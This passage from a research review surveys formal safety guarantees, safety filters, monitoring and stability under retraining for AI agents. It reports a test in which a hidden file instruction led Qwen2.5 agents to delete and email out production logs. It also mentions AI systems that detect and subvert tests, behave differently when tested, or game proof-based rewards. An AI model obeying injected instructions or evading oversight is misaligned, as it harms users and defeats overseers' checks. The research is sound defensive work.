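2. Find all outcome probabilities that are compatible with these counts at a chosen level of confidence.
3. Work backwards from the end of the task. The risk is 1 in an unsafe state. In any other state with k steps left, it is the highest average risk with k − 1 steps left, over all permitted actions and all compatible probabilities.
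4. If the risk at the start exceeds a budget, forbid another action and repeat.

If a call has two possible outcomes and 4,000 records, the estimated probability of each outcome is accurate to about 3.2 percentage points, at 95% confidence across 100 combinations of state and action. If the logs contain too few records of a call to rule out any probability, the program assumes the worst outcome on a list that the designer supplies.

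Risk also grows with the length of the task. If each permitted call causes harm with probability at most 0.5%, ten such calls carry a risk of up to 4.9%. An eleventh would raise that upper bound above a 5% budget.

Because step 3 assumes the worst permitted action, the bound holds for any agent behind the filter, including one that acts at random or tries to do harm. Engineers can replace the language model without recalculating the bound, just as they can retrain a robot's policy behind a safety filter.

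Logs from an agent also raise a statistical problem. Earlier outcomes affect which calls the agent makes later, so the number of records for a given call may depend on that call's outcomes. Baheri and Wei decide in advance how many records to use and discard any surplus, which keeps the bound valid but makes the filter stricter. In a test on a grid, the filter forbade 50.5% of the state–action pairs, but would have forbidden 25.5% if it could have used every record.

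The grid had known probabilities, so the bound could be compared with the true risk. One filter had a certified risk of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. In two further tests, each with 100 independent sets of logs, the true risk never exceeded the certified risk.

### A file system with a hidden hazard

The second environment was a simulated file system. The agent had to get confirmation and then change a file in a production directory. It could do harm by giving itself access before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did either of these.

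Baheri and Wei compared five filters that used the same logs:

| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with an adversarial agent | State–action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimated probabilities as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the logged agent | 0%, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than ten times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses a Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
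| Baheri and Wei's filter | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

A competent agent finished the task 99% of the time with each filter in place. The first two filters failed because they treated a hazard that never appeared in the logs as impossible.

Baheri and Wei then tested their filter on the scripted agent and six language-model agents, with 150 runs each. The language models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two settings for randomness. In 39 of each agent's 150 runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the share of unsafe runs ranged from zero to 84.7% across the agents. With it, none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe, so the average unsafe rate is at most 0.29% with 95% confidence.

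In the less random setting, the largest model obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 attacked runs. The filter blocked every attempt, and the model completed its task as often as it did without the filter (55.3%). The 3-billion-parameter model's success rate in the same setting rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because the model went back to ask for confirmation after the filter blocked its premature attempt to gain access. The smallest model never succeeded in this setting, with or without the filter.

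A certified risk of zero suggests that no permitted sequence of calls could lead to harm, whatever the probabilities. If so, the file system result depended less on the estimated frequencies than on the designer's list of possible outcomes for each call.

### What the designer must supply

The guarantee holds only if that list includes every outcome that can happen. Including outcomes that can't happen only makes the filter stricter. In 2026, agents reached real systems through connections that their test environments were not supposed to have, an example of a wrong dynamics model.

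The designer must also choose enough facts that, once they and the next action are known, the rest of the history does not change the probabilities of what follows. Baheri and Wei tested this on their logs and found no violation with the full set of facts. When they removed the fact that records confirmation, the test detected a violation in four of the seven cases it could check.

But the test is not very sensitive. If the rest of the history can change the outcome probabilities by a total of η, the certified risk may rise by up to η/2 per step. Over ten steps, η = 0.01 could use up a 5% risk budget. The largest difference in the file-system logs was 0.08, and randomly shuffling the data could produce differences of up to about 0.20. The test could therefore miss a dependence large enough to matter. Baheri and Wei say the test can refute a set of facts but never certify one.

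The method also assumes that halting is always safe, but halting midway through a payment or database update could be unsafe. It further assumes that the environment responds to a call in the same way whichever agent makes it, which may not hold for a website that treats some agents differently.

The engineer who chooses the facts also defines "unsafe". If no fact records what an email contains, the certificate does not distinguish a status report from a customer's medical file. For harms the facts do capture, such as deleting production logs, this guarantee is closer to what the designer wants than a bound on a toxicity score.

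Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, doubt that any single filter is enough. They object that such filters need known dynamics, which language-model agents' environments lack. Learning from logs partly answers this objection, but only while the environment behaves as it did when the logs were made.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that each stage of a task needs its own check because the information needed to detect different problems becomes available at different times. Suppose a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms. A program can compare the plan with the request before the robot moves, but detecting that one room is closed for a medical procedure requires current information about the building, and detecting that the robot is about to hit someone requires measurements during the motion. If each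 of three checks holds with probability 99%, all three hold with probability at least 97%, even if their failures are related.

They concede that one component could contain all three stages, so the argument is about when to check, not how many programs to use. The first check is the hardest to certify because it has to compare the plan with what the user meant. Bensalem and colleagues list as an open problem how to translate informal intentions and policies into a form that a program can verify.

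The same difficulty appears when a language model only adjusts the settings of a certified controller. Du and Chan write each setting as an ideal value plus an error. If large errors are rare and the controller responds smoothly to its settings, the system should stay close to its intended behaviour. They call this a design template, not a theorem. The ideal value is the setting that best serves the designer's purpose, so measuring the error requires already knowing that setting.

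## Arguments over stability guarantees for systems that keep being retrained

Most of the certificates described so far cover a system whose policy stays fixed. AI developers rarely leave a policy alone for long, and some researchers want guarantees that cover its changes too. That means dealing with two kinds of motion. While the policy is fixed, the state of the environment follows the *state dynamics*

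x′ = f(x, π_θ(x))

where θ stands for the policy's parameters. Each round of training then changes the parameters according to the *training dynamics*

θ′ = T(θ)

where T depends on the reward, the data and the training algorithm. A certificate for the first equation says nothing about the second.

### Stable training and stable behaviour

The earlier system x′ = x + 0.1u with the policy u = −kx converges if k lies between 0 and 20. Suppose a misspecified reward favours k = 30, and each round of training moves k halfway there. From k = 1, the first round gives k = 15.5. The certificate looks better, because x² now falls by 70% per step instead of 19%. The second round gives k = 22.75, and the system diverges, even though the training itself is stable in the sense that k converges to 30.

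A system can also be stable even if its parameters never settle. If training switches k between 5 and 15 forever, x² still falls by 75% at every step.

Proving the certificate again after each update isn't enough if the policy changes while the system is running. Suppose a system has two state variables, and one policy moves the state from (a, b) to (2b, 0) while another moves it from (a, b) to (0, 2a). Either policy alone brings every state to (0, 0) within two steps. If the policies alternate, (0, 1) goes to (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and keeps doubling. Each policy has a valid certificate, but no continuous Lyapunov function V decreases under both. The designer needs a shared V or a guarantee that each policy runs for long enough between updates.

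A designer can also make a guarantee cover all future retraining by restricting the policies that retraining can produce. If the training program clips k to the range from 5 to 15, x² falls by at least 75% per step, whatever the reward and however often k changes, so the designer doesn't need to know T. For a neural network, though, the verifier would have to cover every permitted setting of the weights as well as every state, and covering the states alone is already hard. A safety filter avoids this problem, but it protects only the set that the designer specified.

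### Feedback between rounds of training

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He objects that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise, and that researchers lack a common way to describe how their methods interact. He proposes a stack of ten layers, from physical circuits up to social institutions, in which the controller at each layer gives the next layer something predictable to build on.

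His worked example joins training to behaviour:

w′ = w − u + noise

y = c·w + noise

Here w is the list of the model's weights, u is the training update, y is a score such as toxicity, and c is a known list of numbers. Standard methods then give the best update rule, and a *Kalman filter* estimates the weights from the score. With a single weight and equal penalties on deviations and updates, the best rule removes about 62% of the deviation in each round.

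With more weights, some can drift without changing the score. Suppose there are two weights with independent noise, and y depends only on the first. The filter gets no information about the second, which drifts at random. If noise moves it by about 0.01 per update, it will typically be about 1 away from its starting value after 10,000 updates, while the score stays on target. A developer can read the weights directly but would have to know which values to aim for. The published update rule steers them towards zero, which in a real network would erase everything it had learned.

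Perrier calls this a toy model. He expects critics to object that large models have billions of parameters and highly nonlinear dynamics. He replies that control theory has methods for uncertain systems, so even approximate models can give useful bounds. This is true if someone can bound the approximation error, but Perrier gives no such bound for training a large network.

The broader argument for feedback does not depend on his equations. Spacecraft reach Mars because engineers keep measuring and correcting deviations from their course. Aiming well at launch would not be enough, because small errors grow along the way. Developers might likewise be able to start a self-improving AI system with imperfect goals, provided they can correct the system after each round of improvement.

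In a simple model, each round of self-improvement multiplies the distance between a system's goals and the intended ones by 1.2. A distance of 0.01 then grows to 2.4 after 30 rounds. If developers halve the distance before each round, it shrinks, because each round then multiplies it by 0.6 overall.

But if their tests read 0.3 too low, they remove half of m − 0.3, and m settles at 0.45 while the tests show 0.15. Delay can also make the correction fail. Removing the whole measured deviation works immediately if the measurement is current, but if it is one round old, the corrections overshoot and the deviation swings back and forth by growing amounts. Developers can avoid this by pausing after each round until the tests are finished.

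The multiplier of 1.2 is invented. The argument works only if corrections outpace the real drift and developers can measure that drift in a model that might behave differently during testing.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that tests alone are too weak for advanced systems, partly because tests can't easily rule out that a system is detecting and subverting them. They propose that developers give such systems a quantitative safety guarantee. It has the same parts as a verified certificate, on a much larger scale: a *world model* in place of the dynamics model, a *safety specification* in place of the permitted set, and a *verifier*. Each part can be more or less rigorous. World models, for example, range from a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, through models that human experts have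 audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The guarantee can also bound the probability of harm instead of proving that harm never happens.

Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, with nothing left to optimise, such as "keep the temperature below 80 degrees" rather than "make as much money as possible".

The guarantee can apply to a system's output instead of the system itself. If an AI system writes a controller and a proof that the controller is safe, a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof. The check doesn't depend on how the AI system was trained, and retraining the system later doesn't change the controller or its proof. This avoids the need to analyze the training dynamics, but only for outputs that people can check before using them.

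### Objections about people, harm and the real world

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the main objections to their own proposal, including that nobody can model people well enough. They agree that a model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both accurate and understandable. They propose instead to describe everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and require the proof to hold in every case.

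A pedestrian who stands one metre from a car's lane and might step out at up to 2 metres per second could be in the lane in half a second. If we ignore the car's length and reaction time, and it can brake at 7 m/s², it is guaranteed to stop or get past in time only at speeds up to 7 metres per second, or about 25 km/h. A car with this guarantee would have to drive slowly past every busy pavement, but the guarantee is possible because physics limits what a pedestrian can do in half a second. There is no comparable limit on what people might do with a piece of advice, or on how an institution might respond to a new technology, so very little advice would pass if the proof had to cover every possible response.

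A related objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. One of three replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is that the guarantee can include uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The limit ε must also hold for the policy in use. Retraining can take a system into situations where the model is less accurate, and optimisation favours such situations if the model's errors make them look good.

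Their second reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. But a harmful plan needs to work in only one way, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. People also may not be able to inspect the AI system's model.

Third, Dalrymple and colleagues say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be false. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest extending the proofs down to the hardware and adding run-time assurance that also checks the model's assumptions.

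The objection about harm is harder to answer. To specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a designer would have to define harm and model in detail what happens to people who follow the advice. The designer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that simpler proxies for harm are likely to fail under strong optimisation, and that learned specifications also have problems. For example, even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data can't uniquely identify a person's reward function.

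They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective, and that AI systems could help people write and criticise specifications. Perrier similarly says that Goodhart's law threatens every method based on optimisation. These replies show that the alternatives share the problem, but not that anyone has solved it. They also point, more convincingly, to narrow specifications. A DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens would be valuable even without a general definition of harm.

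### From safe controllers to verified software

The best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice is *Safeguarded AI*, a programme that Dalrymple directed at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its proof certificates were meant to show that a controller combined with a world model meets its specification. The original plan included funding a team to develop AI systems that could use the programme's mathematical tools.

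The agency dropped that part of the plan shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme instead broadened its toolkit from controlling physical systems to software, hardware and multi-agent systems. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect critical infrastructure. ARIA has since said that the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Its revised thesis describes open-source tools that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified work.

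Specifications and models are far easier to write in these areas. A firewall's environment consists of data packets and code, not people's reactions, and the verified program stays the same when the AI system that wrote it changes. The programme is therefore making progress on outputs that can be checked, but a guarantee about how a general-purpose agent will behave is much further off.

Dalrymple also suggested in the interview that proof checkers would provide a training signal that is harder to hack than ordinary software tests, because a proof must cover every case. This helps with programs that pass the tests but fail elsewhere, but not when the specification itself is wrong. For example, if the specification requires only that no unauthorised packet gets through, a firewall that blocks all traffic satisfies it, and a correct proof would earn full reward.

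### An equation for drifting agents

Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, applies a Lyapunov function to the training dynamics themselves, for institutions that run several generative models that keep adapting. Standard risk management treats each model's parameters as fixed between formal validations and checks each model separately. Nagaraj shows that models that are stable alone can be unstable together.

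Let W_k be the parameters of agent k, or some summary of them. The equation is

rate of change of W_k = −αW_k + γ × average of (Φ − W_j) + noise

The first term pulls each agent back towards zero at rate α. In the second term, Φ is a shared target, γ is the coupling strength, and the average is over the other agents that influence agent k. The Lyapunov function V is half the sum of the squared parameters.

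For two agents with Φ = 0 and no noise, the sum of their parameters shrinks at rate α + γ, while the difference changes at rate γ − α. If γ is greater than α, the agents move apart without limit. With more agents, the threshold depends on which agents influence which others. The table gives the threshold for five agents with α = 0.1.

| Pattern of influence | Threshold in earlier version | Corrected threshold | Threshold in simulation | Proved with V |
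|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent influences every other | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.404 | 0.40 |
| Ring | 0.20 | 0.124 | 0.120 | 0.124 |
| One hub linked to all the others | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.08 |

Because of a sign error, the earlier version attributed the instability to all the agents drifting together, which is the motion that dies out fastest. A ring with γ = 0.15 would have passed the old test and then diverged. The corrected paper still has some inconsistencies. For the hub, it describes the range between 0.08 and 0.10 as unstable in one remark and stable in another. The range is stable, but V can't be used to prove this.

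The paper also proves that one natural check is useless. If the coupling is below the limit proved with V, the expected change in V satisfies the required inequality at every possible W, so checking it at the current weights adds no information. Agents whose weights have grown enormously pass most easily. Yet the paper's monitoring procedure has institutions submit this check daily. Comparing V with its expected long-run level would be more useful, because an agent can fail that test.

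Nagaraj states that the equation is assumed rather than measured, and that the simulations run the equation itself and so are not evidence that real models obey it. The pull towards zero also can't represent ordinary training, because setting all of a generative model's weights to zero destroys it. Nagaraj suggests measuring W from a validated reference point, or applying the equation only to a small set of adjustable parameters.

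The result also depends heavily on one assumption about the coupling. Nagaraj describes it as a pull towards the shared target and the other agents, but −γW_j pushes each agent away from the others. If we replace it with a real pull, γ(W_j − W_k), the difference between two agents shrinks at rate α + 2γ, so the system is stable for every γ and there is no critical threshold. We would need data from real models to decide which equation is closer to the truth, if either is.

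Another simulation is meant to show that checking agents one by one can miss a coordinated drift. The same small push acts on ten uncoupled agents and raises their average V from 0.0249 to 0.0414. No agent exceeds its own alarm level of twice the normal value, but the total exceeds the joint alarm level of 1.5 times the normal total. This difference comes from the choice of alarm levels, since nine of the ten individual alarms would also have gone off if set at 1.5 times the normal value. Joint monitoring does have an advantage, because independent noise partly averages out across agents and allows a tighter limit, but the simulation does not test how large that advantage is.

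### Monitoring drift with a threshold

Sahoo and colleagues take measurements instead of assuming an equation. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, had Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, repeatedly improve its answers to 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness. After each cycle, they compared the answer with the first one and computed a *Goal Drift Index*:

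0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in the distribution of answers + 0.21 × change in format + 0.12 × change in vocabulary

They set the weights and the alarm threshold, 0.44, using a small set of labelled examples. A task stopped when the index passed the threshold, when all constraints failed, when quality stopped changing, when the risk of losing earlier gains became too high, or after 20 cycles. Comparing each answer with the first one is sensible because it detects small changes that add up over many cycles, which comparing each answer only with the previous one could miss.

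| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 |

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that self-improvement can raise quality while preserving alignment. But each "improved model" in the experiment is the same model with a new prompt and unchanged weights, so the results are about revising answers rather than training dynamics. They also ran no comparison without monitoring and only expect that drift would have been worse. The low averages partly reflect the stopping rule, because a run ends when it crosses the threshold. Some of the reporting is also unreliable, since the paper gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%.

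The index measures change, which may be good or bad. Correcting a false answer could raise the index a lot, while changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a long medical answer would hardly affect it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not reveal a problem that was there from the start, and that human oversight may stop working for highly capable or deceptive systems.

To measure training dynamics, researchers would have to track some goal-related behaviour through many rounds of real retraining, fit an update rule to some rounds, and test whether it predicts the others. The test should include rounds in which developers change the reward or try to correct the model, since a guarantee would have to cover those. The rule may also need to include any learned certificate, because a certificate can hinder later changes to the policy, as it did on Cirrincione and Fagiolini's simulated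 robot arm.
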